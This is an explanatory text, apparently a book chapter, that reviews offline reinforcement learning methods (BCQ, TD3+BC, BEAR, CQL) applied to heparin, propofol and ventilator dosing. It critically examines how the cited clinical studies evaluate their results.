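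In the correct pairing, the state is the measurements up to four o'clock and the action is the dose given after then, so 66 is paired with 0.05. Sun and Tang align their data this way, following earlier work by Tang and colleagues. Limiting the policy to common doses would not reveal the error, because both rates are common. Testing the policy on other records paired in the same wrong way would not reveal it either.

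Fixed windows can cause harm even with the right pairing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on fixed schedules adapt poorly to irregular ones, and that standard retrospective evaluation on similarly processed data cannot detect this.

### Shorter windows

With correct pairing, window length matters more, because the dose from four to eight o'clock now depends on a summary that reaches back to midnight. Jeter and colleagues had objected to the AI Clinician's four-hour windows, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that they are "quite coarse" but defended them as a compromise with the available data. Shorter windows let a policy respond sooner, but more of them contain no new measurement.

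Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They kept the 25-action grid, scaled the fluid bins to the length of the window, and trained the policies with BCQ, which here ruled out any action clinicians were unlikely to take in a given state. For a fair comparison, they tested each policy on data cut into all four window lengths. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a score is roughly the estimated percentage of patients who survive. The clinicians' score was 94.1.

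On hourly test data, the policies trained with one-hour and two-hour windows scored 95.8 and 96.3, and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but the evidence for that score was weaker. On four-hour test data, the one-, two- and four-hour policies all scored about 94.9. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall. This held only when they trained with a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. When a neural network estimated that behaviour instead, the ranking changed from one test to the next.

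These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval is 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy on hourly data and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. WIS reweights patients so unevenly that the roughly 2,750 test stays carried about as much information as 47 equally weighted stays for the two-hour policy and 26 for the four-hour policy. At 5.9% mortality, 47 patients would include about three deaths.

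Shorter time windows make this worse, because overlap shrinks with every decision and an 80-hour stay contains 80 hourly decisions instead of 20 four-hourly ones. These scores are therefore a weaker reason to use shorter windows than the fact that a blood pressure from the past hour is more useful for choosing the next dose than an average over the past four. Sun and Tang also found that the selected policies distributed doses very differently from clinicians, even though BCQ had excluded the actions clinicians were unlikely to take.

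## Heparin again: choosing only among doses clinicians might have given

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the algorithm behind Sun and Tang's policies, to address extrapolation error. BCQ learns which doses clinicians tend to give in each state, then uses the critic to choose only among those. Researchers have since applied it to heparin.

### The continuous version

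BCQ replaces DDPG's actor with two networks. The first, a generative model G, learns from the records to produce random doses like those clinicians gave in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues used a variational autoencoder for G. During training, its encoder compresses a state and the recorded dose into a few random numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the dose from the state and those numbers. After training, the decoder can turn a state and fresh random numbers into a new, plausible dose. The second network, ξ, slightly adjusts each proposed dose.

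To choose a dose, BCQ does the following:

1. Draw n doses from G for the patient's state. The robot experiments used n = 10.
2. Shift each dose by an amount between −Φ and Φ, which ξ supplies.
3. Estimate the Q-value of each shifted dose and pick the highest.

As a formula:

π(s) = the dose aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), where a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ

The adjusting network trains as DDPG's actor does, but it can't change a dose by more than Φ. Without this network, BCQ would need a great many samples to find the best dose in a narrow range.

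BCQ chooses the next dose in the critic's targets the same way, so bootstrapping relies mostly on value estimates for doses near the recorded ones. It also trains two critics and gives the lower estimate a weight of 0.75 and the higher one 0.25. If they estimate 0.8 and 1.2, the value in the target is 0.9. The two estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce, so the weighting lowers the value of treatments that lead to unfamiliar states.

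The earlier three-dose example shows what the limit Φ does. Clinicians gave 8, 11 or 14 units, the best dose was 14, and a straight-line critic wrongly rated 20 highest. Suppose G proposes exactly the three recorded doses:

| Limit Φ (units) | Dose chosen | Critic's estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.08 | 0 |

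The critic is equally wrong in every row, but a small Φ limits the harm. With Φ = 0, BCQ picks the sampled dose with the highest estimated value, and if it also draws only one sample, it reduces to behaviour cloning. When Φ covers the whole dose range and the number of samples, n, grows without limit, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning. On expert data from the hopping robot, Fujimoto and colleagues found that performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable as Φ increased.

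The number of samples matters too, even at Φ = 0. Suppose 2% of similar patients received a dose whose value the critic overestimates, and G generates that dose 2% of the time. The dose has an 18% chance of appearing among ten samples and an 87% chance among 100. With ten samples, the same patient could therefore get different recommendations on different runs.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that had produced the data in all of the main robot tests, and its value estimates were stable where DDPG's diverged. One test used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while DDPG and behaviour cloning did poorly. This is encouraging for hospital records, which also mix good and bad decisions, but random mistakes are easier to filter out than mistakes a hospital repeats with the same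 kinds of patient.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative without a generative model. They trained four or ten critics and had the policy pick the action for which the critics' value estimates differed least. The estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

### The discrete version and its threshold

When doses come in bins, a network can output the probability of every bin, so there is no need to sample. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, allow a bin only if its probability is high enough relative to that of the most common bin:

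G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ, with the maximum over all bins a′

The policy picks the allowed bin with the highest Q-value. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 makes the policy imitate clinicians' most common choice.

Take 100 similar patients and three dose bands, with invented values:

| Dose band | Share of patients | Share relative to the most common band | Estimated Q-value |
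| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 38% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| High | 2% | 0.03 | 1.40 |

The estimate for the high band is inflated because it depends on two patients who happened to do well. With τ = 0.3, the rule excludes that band and the policy chooses the middle one, which is better than what most clinicians chose. With τ = 0.02, all three bands pass and the policy chooses the high one, just as ordinary Q-learning would.

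Because the threshold is relative, its effect depends on how much clinicians agree. With τ = 0.3, a band in this example needs a share above 18%. If 95% of patients had received the same band, no other band could qualify. If the most common band had only 25%, any band above 7.5% would qualify. So the policy can depart from the usual choice only where clinicians already differ.

The rule also ignores the number of similar patients. It allows a dose band that 38% of ten similar patients received (about four cases) but excludes one that 2% of 10,000 received (200 cases), although the second band's estimated value is probably far more reliable.

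Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested the discrete version of BCQ on nine Atari games, using 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained agent. Randomly mixing value estimates, which had worked very well for Agarwal and colleagues on logs of an agent's whole learning history, did poorly on these narrower data. BCQ outperformed every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the agent that had produced the data when that agent played without its deliberate random moves. The researchers describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true reinforcement learning.

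Trained on records from a hospital with one established protocol, BCQ would probably produce a more consistent version of current practice and would be unlikely to learn a much better way to dose.

### Heparin in six dose bins

Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, applied the discrete version to 1,838 MIMIC-III patients with 1,911 admissions. They used 7 to 72 hours of data per admission, with one decision an hour. They sorted doses into six bins, one for no heparin and five with equal shares of the remaining doses. The reward is the aPTT formula of Nemati and colleagues.

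They compared BCQ with three algorithms that have no constraint: DQN and two refinements of it, Double DQN and Dueling DQN. The scores are WIS estimates of the return for the 20% of data they had set aside for testing:

| Policy | Estimated return |
| --- | --- |
| BCQ | 3.48 |
| Dueling DQN | 1.58 |
| Double DQN | 0.14 |
| DQN | 0.12 |
| Clinicians | −2.47 |

For scale, a patient whose aPTT stayed in range for a full day would score about 21. BCQ's scores also varied less across five random seeds than the other methods' did, as one would hope from a method that avoids unsupported doses.

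The gap between BCQ and the clinicians is less convincing. Each score comes from an algorithm's best-performing version during training, and Lim and colleagues checked performance about 500 times, so the best result may be partly due to chance. WIS can also depend on very few patients when there are up to 72 decisions to match. Even plain DQN, which often fails on fixed data, scored higher than the clinicians.

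The paper compares how often the policy and the clinicians used each bin overall, and the policy gave high doses more often. Lim and colleagues call the policy more aggressive and suggest that further constraints could moderate it. The paper doesn't report how often the policy and the clinicians chose the same bin.

The threshold does not prevent such a shift. If clinicians gave a high dose to 40% of a group of patients and a lower dose to the other 60%, the policy may give the high dose to all of them. A full day of these doses might fall outside usual practice even though each hourly dose would be within it.

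The choice of state is a bigger problem. The policy takes 16 measurements as input, including weight, blood pressure and platelet count, but neither the patient's aPTT nor the doses already given, much like the sedation policy of Eghbali and colleagues. Lim and colleagues use aPTT only to compute the reward.

This omission also weakens the constraint. The generative model estimates what clinicians gave to patients with the same 16 values, but some of those patients may have an aPTT of 45 seconds and need more heparin, while others are at 120 seconds and need less. A high dose that clinicians often gave at 45 seconds could pass the threshold for a patient at 120 seconds, for whom it would be dangerous.

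Lim and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations, the dose bins and a reward based on aPTT alone. Two of the team, Lim and Lee (2024), address the second in a follow-up, *OMG-RL*. They argue that clinicians also consider emergencies, other illnesses and other drugs, so their method infers the reward from the doses clinicians chose. This captures more of the clinicians' reasoning, but it also builds their habits into the definition of a good outcome.

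### A starting dose, and heparin in sepsis

Qiu and colleagues had already used BCQ for heparin in 2022, as Lim and Lee note. The system Qiu and colleagues built aims to find the best initial dose for MIMIC-III patients. It compresses each patient's record into a shorter set of numbers, called a latent representation, and then generates doses within a limited range. The compression makes it easier to find similar patients, but if it loses a detail that affects dosing, such as poor kidney function, the generative model will treat patients as similar when they are not.

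A later study covers heparin for surgical patients with sepsis, in whom its benefit is still disputed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, compared BCQ with four other algorithms, using five dose bins, the top one covering everything above 3.5 units/kg/h. They concede that this could confuse users and recommend continuous doses for future work.

They also say that one reason to use offline methods such as BCQ is that medical guidelines limit which actions are permissible. But they do not report how often any of the policies recommended a dose that was rare for the patient's state. Their main comparison cannot show this, because it relies on patients whose clinicians mostly made the recommended choice. Mortality was 0.94% among patients whose treatment matched BCQ and 1.83% under the physicians' actual treatment, but healthier patients may have matched more often.

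The 1.83% is puzzling because the same paper reports a 90-day mortality of 22.5% for its MIMIC-IV patients who had heparin after abdominal surgery. The researchers split very long records, so the lower figure may be a rate per segment of treatment rather than per patient.

### Unseen doses, rare doses and the choice of threshold

BCQ's protection depends on its generative model, which can be inaccurate. Suppose that in some state half the clinicians stop the heparin infusion and half continue it at 18 units/kg/h. The decoder's output changes smoothly with its random inputs, so if some inputs produce 0 and others 18, some inputs in between will produce 9, a rate nobody used. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the random inputs to a narrow range to limit such outputs, but this doesn't rule out doses between two common ones.

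In a simulated running robot, they also found that the value estimates became unstable in some runs after slight changes to BCQ's settings. They suspected that the generative model was proposing actions outside the data. The robot still ran well, probably because BCQ continued to copy much of the recorded behaviour. Newer work uses the same generative model, including *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, which applies BCQ to insulin doses.

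Dose bins prevent invented doses, but the network can still misestimate how common a bin is for an unusual patient. For a 45 kg patient, for example, it might assign too high a probability to a bin that is common only in heavier patients.

The opposite mistake is to exclude a good dose because it is rare. Even if the high band in the three-band example were truly worth 1.40, τ = 0.3 would exclude it. This matters most where usual practice is poor, and *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* describes real treatment datasets as dominated by suboptimal examples. In such data, filtering by how common a dose is may remove good doses and keep bad ones.

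Setting the threshold below which a dose counts as too rare is a clinical judgement. A threshold that is reasonable for a drug with mild side effects could be reckless for heparin. In practice, it tends to appear in a list of technical settings. Lim and colleagues list τ = 0.3 alongside the learning rate and batch size. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used the same threshold for Atari games.

Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, chose their threshold by grid search, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best. They trained discrete BCQ on 22,502 trial patients taking warfarin, another drug that slows clotting, and tested it on 5,730 patients from a separate trial. For every 10% increase in how closely a clinic's dosing followed the BCQ policy, patients' time in the target range was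 6.78% higher. BCQ did about as well as a simple published rule based only on the latest clotting test, for which the figure was 6.10%.

A search like this needs a reliable score. For a fixed critic, lowering τ can raise the highest estimated value but never lower it, because it adds doses to choose from and removes none. Tuning τ by the critic's own estimates would therefore tend to loosen the constraint and let back in the overestimated doses it was meant to exclude.

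## Propofol during surgery: penalising distance from the anaesthetist

BCQ needs a generative model of clinicians' dosing, and errors in that model let unsupported doses through. A simpler policy constraint needs no such model. It adds a penalty to ordinary actor-critic training that grows with the distance between the actor's dose and the clinician's. Researchers have tried such penalties for propofol dosing in intensive care and during surgery.

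### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added such a penalty to TD3, the successor to DDPG. In their algorithm, TD3+BC, the actor maximises

average over the records of [ λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

where a is the recorded dose. The first term pulls the actor towards the dose with the highest estimated value, and the second is behaviour cloning. With λ = 0 the actor only imitates, and with a very large λ the algorithm is plain TD3.

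In the three-dose example, clinicians gave 8, 11 or 14 units, an average of 11, and the critic's estimate rose by 0.167 per unit. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives a dose of 11 + λ/12:

| λ | Dose chosen | Critic's estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 13 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 120 | 20 (the limit) | 2.08 | 0 |

So the choice of λ determines whether the policy is a useful improvement or repeats the original failure. Above λ = 72, the policy does worse than one that always gives the average dose. As with BCQ's threshold, the critic's estimate doesn't help choose λ.

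The TD3+BC formula for the dose contains only the average of the recorded doses, not their spread, so agreement among clinicians does not keep the policy closer to their doses. If every clinician had given 11 units and the critic had the same slope, λ = 24 would still produce 13 units, a dose that nobody had tried. BCQ with a small limit Φ would stay close to 11.

### How λ is scaled

Fujimoto and Gu measure actions on a scale from −1 to 1, so the squared distance for one drug can never exceed 4. Q-values have no such limit. If researchers score survival as 100 instead of 1, every Q-value becomes 100 times larger and the penalty hardly matters. To prevent this, Fujimoto and Gu set

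λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the recorded doses)

and use α = 2.5. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 now changes nothing.

Adding a constant to every Q-value still changes the dose the actor chooses, even though the ranking of the doses stays the same. In the example, with doses rescaled so that 0 units is −1 and 20 units is 1, the average Q-value estimate for the recorded doses is 0.58. This makes λ 4.3, equivalent to about 430 in the table, and the actor chooses the limit of 20 units. Adding 10 to every Q-value lowers λ to 0.24, and the actor chooses 13 units.

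When a task involves many decisions, most of a Q-value comes from later rewards that the current dose barely affects, so Q-values tend to be large compared with the differences in Q-value between doses. This is probably one reason α = 2.5 worked across the simulated robot tasks. The same value may therefore not suit a drug with one or two decisions per patient.

On 15 robot datasets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning and 975 for the best competing method. That competing method took more than three times as long to train as TD3+BC. Changing α between 2 and 3 made almost no difference to performance, but performance fell on some tasks when α was 1 or 4.

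Fujimoto and Gu also report a problem that the penalty did not solve. Policies trained online performed about equally well from one episode to the next, but those trained offline, including TD3+BC's, sometimes did very badly in a single episode despite a good average. A dosing policy with this problem would do well on average but very badly for a few patients. The performance of policies trained offline also depended on exactly when training stopped.

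### When clinicians split between two doses

Suppose half the clinicians gave 8 units to patients in some state and the other half gave 14. The average squared distance from the recorded doses is 18 at 8 or 14 units but only 9 at 11 units, so the penalty pulls the policy towards 11 units even if no clinician gave that dose. In the example 11 units happens to be a reasonable dose, but a heparin rate halfway between stopping and continuing may suit no patient.

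The same thing happens whenever a model learns to imitate by minimising squared error. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that a model trained this way learns the average action, which is a poor choice where some drivers turn left and others turn right.

Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this. They generated 10,000 actions in four tight clusters, placed like the points of a compass around an empty centre, and gave one cluster the highest average reward. TD3+BC missed the best cluster because its penalty drew the policy towards the empty centre. BCQ also missed it, because its generative model filled in the gaps between clusters and the policy chose actions there. Their own method found the best cluster. It represents the policy as a diffusion model, which turns random noise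 into an action through a series of small corrections and can reproduce several separate clusters.

In practice the weakness may matter less than this test suggests. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that, in 15 of 16 settings, DDPG plus an imitation term matched or beat a method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline. But these results come mostly from simulated robots, and split decisions may be more common where two schools of doctors treat the same illness differently.

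### Constraining support instead of distance

Kumar and colleagues proposed a different kind of constraint in 2019. They argued that a policy need not resemble usual practice as long as it avoids doses that clinicians almost never gave. Formally, π(a | s) must be 0 wherever β(a | s) is below a threshold ε. If clinicians gave either 8 or 14 units, the policy may give every patient 14, but it may not give 11.

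Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates this rule with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of doses using a measure of similarity k:

MMD² = (average k within the policy's doses) + (average k within the recorded doses) − 2 × (average k between the two)

For illustration, let k be 1 for identical doses and halve with every 3 units of difference. The recorded doses are half 8 and half 14:

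| Policy | Average squared distance | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or 14 at random, like the clinicians | 18 | 0 |
| Always 14 | 18 | 0.38 |
| Always 11 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Always 20 | 90 | 1.31 |

Squared distance gives the smallest penalty at 11 units, whereas MMD penalises 14 less than 11. MMD still penalises a policy that always gives 14, because it compares whole distributions. Kumar and colleagues found that this penalty weakens when they compute MMD from only a few sampled doses, which show little more than the range. They therefore used small samples, and four worked slightly better than ten.

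The weak point is again the model of what clinicians do. A patient's exact state usually occurs only once in the records, so there is only one recorded dose to compare with. Kumar and colleagues therefore fit a bell-shaped distribution to the recorded actions and sample from it. A simple bell curve fitted to doses of 8 and 14 peaks at 11, which brings back the problem the support constraint was meant to solve. In the four-cluster test, BEAR's policy chose actions more or less at random.

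Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) compared these constraints on 15 robot datasets in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. BEAR scored 582 in total and TD3+BC 1,013, but SPOT, a later method that constrains support as BEAR does, scored 1,140. Constraining support therefore seems sound, but it depends heavily on how well the algorithm models past behaviour. Their own method scored 1,195 without such a model, by searching only within a small distance of each recorded action. In the split example, a radius of 1 unit would limit the search to doses from 7 to 9 and from 13 to 15, which excludes 11.

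Mao and colleagues also prove a limit on penalties like TD3+BC's. The closer a policy has to stay to usual practice overall, the less it can improve on that practice, even if the records contain excellent treatment by a minority of doctors.

### Propofol in 1,293 operations

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, trained a policy to set the propofol infusion during brain and nerve surgery. They began with 6,303 operations at West China Hospital and kept 1,293 after removing those that were very short, used inhaled anaesthetics, or lacked doses or vital signs. These operations provided 284,281 records taken a minute apart, an average of about three hours and 40 minutes per operation.

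The state has 19 variables, including the patient's age, sex, size and fitness for surgery, the dose of the opioid sufentanil, and the current and two previous blood pressure readings. The action is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the infusion as a fraction of the highest propofol dose in the dataset. Cai and colleagues describe this as safer, but the upper limit is the same for every patient, whatever their condition.

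The reward is 1 if mean arterial pressure is within 15% of a target, 0.5 if it is within 30%, and −1 otherwise. With a target of 80 mmHg, a pressure of 56 would still earn 0.5. The researchers wanted a second term, a penalty on propofol, to discourage high doses only when blood pressure is near the target. But the printed formula multiplies the dose by the relative distance from the target, so the penalty is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, which is the reverse of what they describe.

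The target is a more serious problem, because it is the patient's average pressure over the whole operation. The state includes this average, so in the first minute the policy has information about pressures hours later, which no anaesthetist could give it during a real operation. The average is also a questionable goal, because a patient whose pressure averaged 55 mmHg would have a target of 55, and the policy would earn the full pressure reward for keeping it there.

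### The constraint and the results

The algorithm, Policy Constraint Q-Learning (PCQL), builds on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar doses, and adds a constraint on the actor. One network predicts the patient's next state from the current state and the actor's proposed dose. A second network infers from those two states which dose was given between them. If the inferred dose differs from the proposed one, the algorithm treats the proposal as implausible. TD3+BC instead measures how far the proposed dose is from the anaesthetist's dose.

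This check tests whether the two networks agree, and they can agree on a dose that no patient received. Suppose the first network has learned that pressure falls by half a point per unit of propofol, and the second has learned that each one-point fall means two units were given. If the proposed dose is 20 units, the first network predicts a 10-point fall, and the second infers 20 units from that fall. The dose passes even if no patient received more than 14 units. Networks often reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so the check may work in many cases, but it is not guaranteed to.

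Cai and colleagues considered comparing the two doses directly too strict, so they compared the networks' internal representations instead. Their printed formula compares the first network's output with itself and omits the second network, which is presumably a misprint.

They estimated returns with fitted Q-evaluation and measured how far each policy's doses were from the anaesthetists':

| Policy | Predicted return | Average dose error |
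| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaesthetists | 59.1 | – |
| Soft actor-critic (no constraint) | 43.3 | 78.6% |
| BCQ | 64.9 | 20.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| TD3+BC | 66.7 | 9.8% |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 69.0 | 12.2% |
| PCQL | 73.1 | 7.9% |

The clearest result is that soft actor-critic failed. Its doses were far from the anaesthetists' and its predicted return was the lowest. PCQL's dose error was 1.0 percentage point lower than conservative Q-learning's, but that difference is smaller than the spread reported for either method (1.5 points for PCQL and 2.4 for conservative Q-learning). PCQL's error was 1.9 points lower than TD3+BC's, which is slightly more than the spread of either (1.5 for PCQL and 1.8 for TD3+BC).

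PCQL's predicted return is 24% higher than the anaesthetists', although its doses differ from theirs by only 8% on average. Its mean dose is 3.72 mg/kg/h, compared with their 3.92. Cai and colleagues note that two experienced anaesthetists may differ by 1 mg/kg/h on the same case, which is five times the difference between those means. Perhaps small changes at the right moments matter a lot, but I would want a gain this large confirmed by something other than a network trained on the same kind of records.

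Propofol is given to keep the patient anaesthetised, but neither the state nor the reward includes a measure of anaesthetic depth. PCQL's doses follow blood pressure more closely than the anaesthetists' do (correlation 0.245 versus 0.081), and the researchers take this as a sign of more responsive care. But a policy that cuts propofol whenever pressure drops could earn a high reward while the patient wakes up. Moore and colleagues' controller, by contrast, received a brain-activity score every five seconds.

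The comparison also lacks a policy trained only to imitate the anaesthetists, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from imitation alone. And the policy saw each patient's real history at every minute, so its errors could not build up. Nobody has given a patient the doses it recommends. Cai and colleagues call for clinical validation, and say it is not yet established that scores like theirs match real patients' outcomes.

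### Agreement as a measure of success

Three years earlier, *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020) added an imitation term to an actor-critic for intensive care. The actor maximises (1 − ε) times the reinforcement learning objective minus ε times the error in predicting the clinician's action. The paper does not give the value of ε. It uses data from 8,860 MIMIC-III admissions, divides them into ten-minute steps and sorts propofol into four dose bins.

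The policy agreed with clinicians on whether to keep a patient on the ventilator or take them off 99.55% of the time, compared with 99.48% without the imitation term. A rule that always predicts no change would do almost as well, because the state includes whether the patient is currently on the ventilator and the study kept only patients ventilated for at least 24 hours. Over 144 ten-minute steps with one removal, that rule would be right 99.3% of the time.

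For propofol, the versions with and without the imitation term both picked the clinician's bin in 41.5% of test cases. The imitation term reduced the mean squared error from 3.10 to 2.49, so the wrong choices were closer on average to the clinicians' doses. Yu, Ren and Dong conclude that their method improves the therapeutic effect, but they measured only agreement with clinicians, which is what the imitation term trains for. They also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged from intensive care, so the critic had few examples of treatment that ended badly.

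The 2026 sedation study, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used the TD3+BC objective with α = 2 for four kinds of drug. Both of its policies agreed closely with clinicians on average, which the paper presents as evidence that the penalty worked. But its agreement measure divides each difference in dose by the largest recorded dose of that drug. If the largest dose is 100 units and a patient received 5, a policy that recommends 10, twice the dose given, still has 95% agreement.

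The two policies nevertheless treated the sickest patients in opposite ways. As the number of long-term illnesses rose, the policy trained only to reduce pain gave more opioid and less propofol than clinicians did, while the policy trained to reduce both pain and deaths cut back on opioids and relied more on propofol. A penalty on average distance allows this because a large departure from clinicians' doses in a small group of patients adds little to the average.

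## Ventilator settings: lowering the value of rarely used treatments

BCQ and TD3+BC restrict which doses a policy can choose, but a critic can still overestimate the value of doses outside those limits. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead, lowering its estimates for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Researchers have used it to choose settings for mechanical ventilators.

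Several ventilator settings work like doses. The oxygen fraction is the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, from 21% (room air) to 100%. The tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) keeps the lungs from emptying completely between breaths. All three vary continuously and can do harm if set too high. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite studies that link large tidal volumes to lung injury and death, and high PEEP to collapsed lungs and inflammation.

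As with heparin, the patient's size matters. A 500 ml breath is about 7 ml/kg for a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg, within the usual range of 4 to 8 ml/kg, but about 11 ml/kg for one with an ideal weight of 45 kg.

### How CQL changes the estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the critic's usual loss:

α × [average Q(s, a) for doses drawn from μ − average Q(s, a) for recorded doses] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

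Here y is the usual target, μ is a distribution of doses to penalise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the values of doses drawn from μ and raises the values of doses that clinicians gave. These two effects cancel for a dose that is as common in the records as in μ.

If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and dose, we can solve for the result exactly. Setting the derivative for one entry to zero gives α(μ − β) + β(Q − y) = 0, and therefore

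Q(s, a) = y − α(μ(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

The rarer a dose is, the smaller β is and the more its value falls. Take the three dose bands from the discussion of BCQ, where two lucky patients had inflated the value of the high band, and let μ be uniform, so that each band has a probability of one third:

| Dose band | Share of patients | μ/β − 1 | Value before | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
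| Low | 60% | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 2.66 |
| Middle | 38% | −0.12 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| High | 2% | 15.67 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.62 | −76.93 |

At α = 0.02, the penalty is too weak, and the policy still chooses the high band. At α = 0.05, it chooses the middle band, which is the best supported choice. At α = 5, it chooses the low band only because that band is the most common.

Any α between about 0.03 and 1.55 leads to the middle band here, which is a comfortable margin. But this range depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them all by 100 would move it to about 3 to 155. Like BCQ's threshold, the penalty doesn't account for the number of cases behind a dose's share.

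The main version of CQL makes μ proportional to exp(Q) rather than uniform, so it puts the largest penalty on the doses that the critic currently rates highest. In the example, μ would initially give the high band a probability of about a half instead of a third. CQL uses the recorded doses directly in its loss, so it needs no separate model of what clinicians do and avoids the errors that such a model can introduce in BCQ.

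### The lower bound and its limits

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL does not overestimate a policy's value if μ is the policy itself and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. In each state, the penalty lowers the policy's average value by α times the sum of (π − β)²/β over all doses. This sum is zero if the policy doses exactly as clinicians did and positive otherwise.

The guarantee covers only the average over the doses the policy gives, so the estimate for an individual dose can still be too high. In the table, α = 5 raises the value of the low band from 0.44 to 2.66. A policy that always gave the low dose would look far better than it is. The guarantee does not prevent this because the proof requires μ to match the policy, and μ was uniform. The proof also assumes that clinicians gave every dose at least occasionally.

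A further problem is that a neural network has no separate entry for each dose, so changing one estimate changes others. In the earlier straight-line example, clinicians gave 8, 11 or 14 units, and the critic valued 20 units at 2.08, although the true value was 0. Suppose μ is uniform from 0 to 20 units and α is 1. Doses from μ average 10 units and recorded doses average 11, so the penalty makes the line steeper and raises the estimate at 20 units to 3.58. The main version concentrates μ on the doses with the highest estimates, which would lower the estimate at 20 units instead. Kumar and colleagues extend their proof to linear critics and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

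Their experiments suggest that the bound often holds anyway. On three datasets from the hopping robot, CQL's average estimates were 7 to 43 points below the returns the policies earned. A common alternative, training 20 critics and using the lowest estimate, gave values that were 2,470 to 885,000 points too high.

CQL did especially well on data that mixed random and expert behaviour. It scored between 91 and 111 on three simulated robots, while the best competing scores ranged from 3 to 53. With only 1% of the Atari logs, where the agents of Agarwal and colleagues had done badly, it beat both competing methods in all five games. Its advantage was less consistent on recordings that included human demonstrations with a robotic hand. On one pen-turning dataset, behaviour cloning scored 57 and the better version of CQL scored 40.

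### DeepVent and double DQN

A table-based ventilator policy in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) had an estimated return of 83.3, compared with 51.1 for physicians. Kondrup and colleagues reused much of that study's set-up and trained a neural network with CQL. Their system, DeepVent, covers the first 72 hours of ventilation in MIMIC-III, in four-hour windows. It divides oxygen fraction, tidal volume and PEEP into seven ranges each, giving 343 possible actions.

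The final reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. A smaller reward at each step tracks the change in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's vital signs and laboratory results are from normal. The printed formula rewards an increase in this score, which means the patient got sicker, so it presumably contains a misprint.

The state has 36 variables, including oxygen saturation, but not the current ventilator settings. A patient with 95% saturation on room air and one who needs pure oxygen to reach 95% can therefore have similar states, apart from differences reflected in the SOFA score.

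Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated DeepVent's value at 0.743, while the physicians' recorded returns averaged 0.502. Ignoring discounting, that difference would mean a fall in deaths from 25% to 13%, an extraordinary effect for ventilator settings alone. Behaviour cloning, which only imitates the physicians, also scored higher than they did, at 0.572. Part of DeepVent's advantage may therefore come from comparing FQE estimates with recorded returns.

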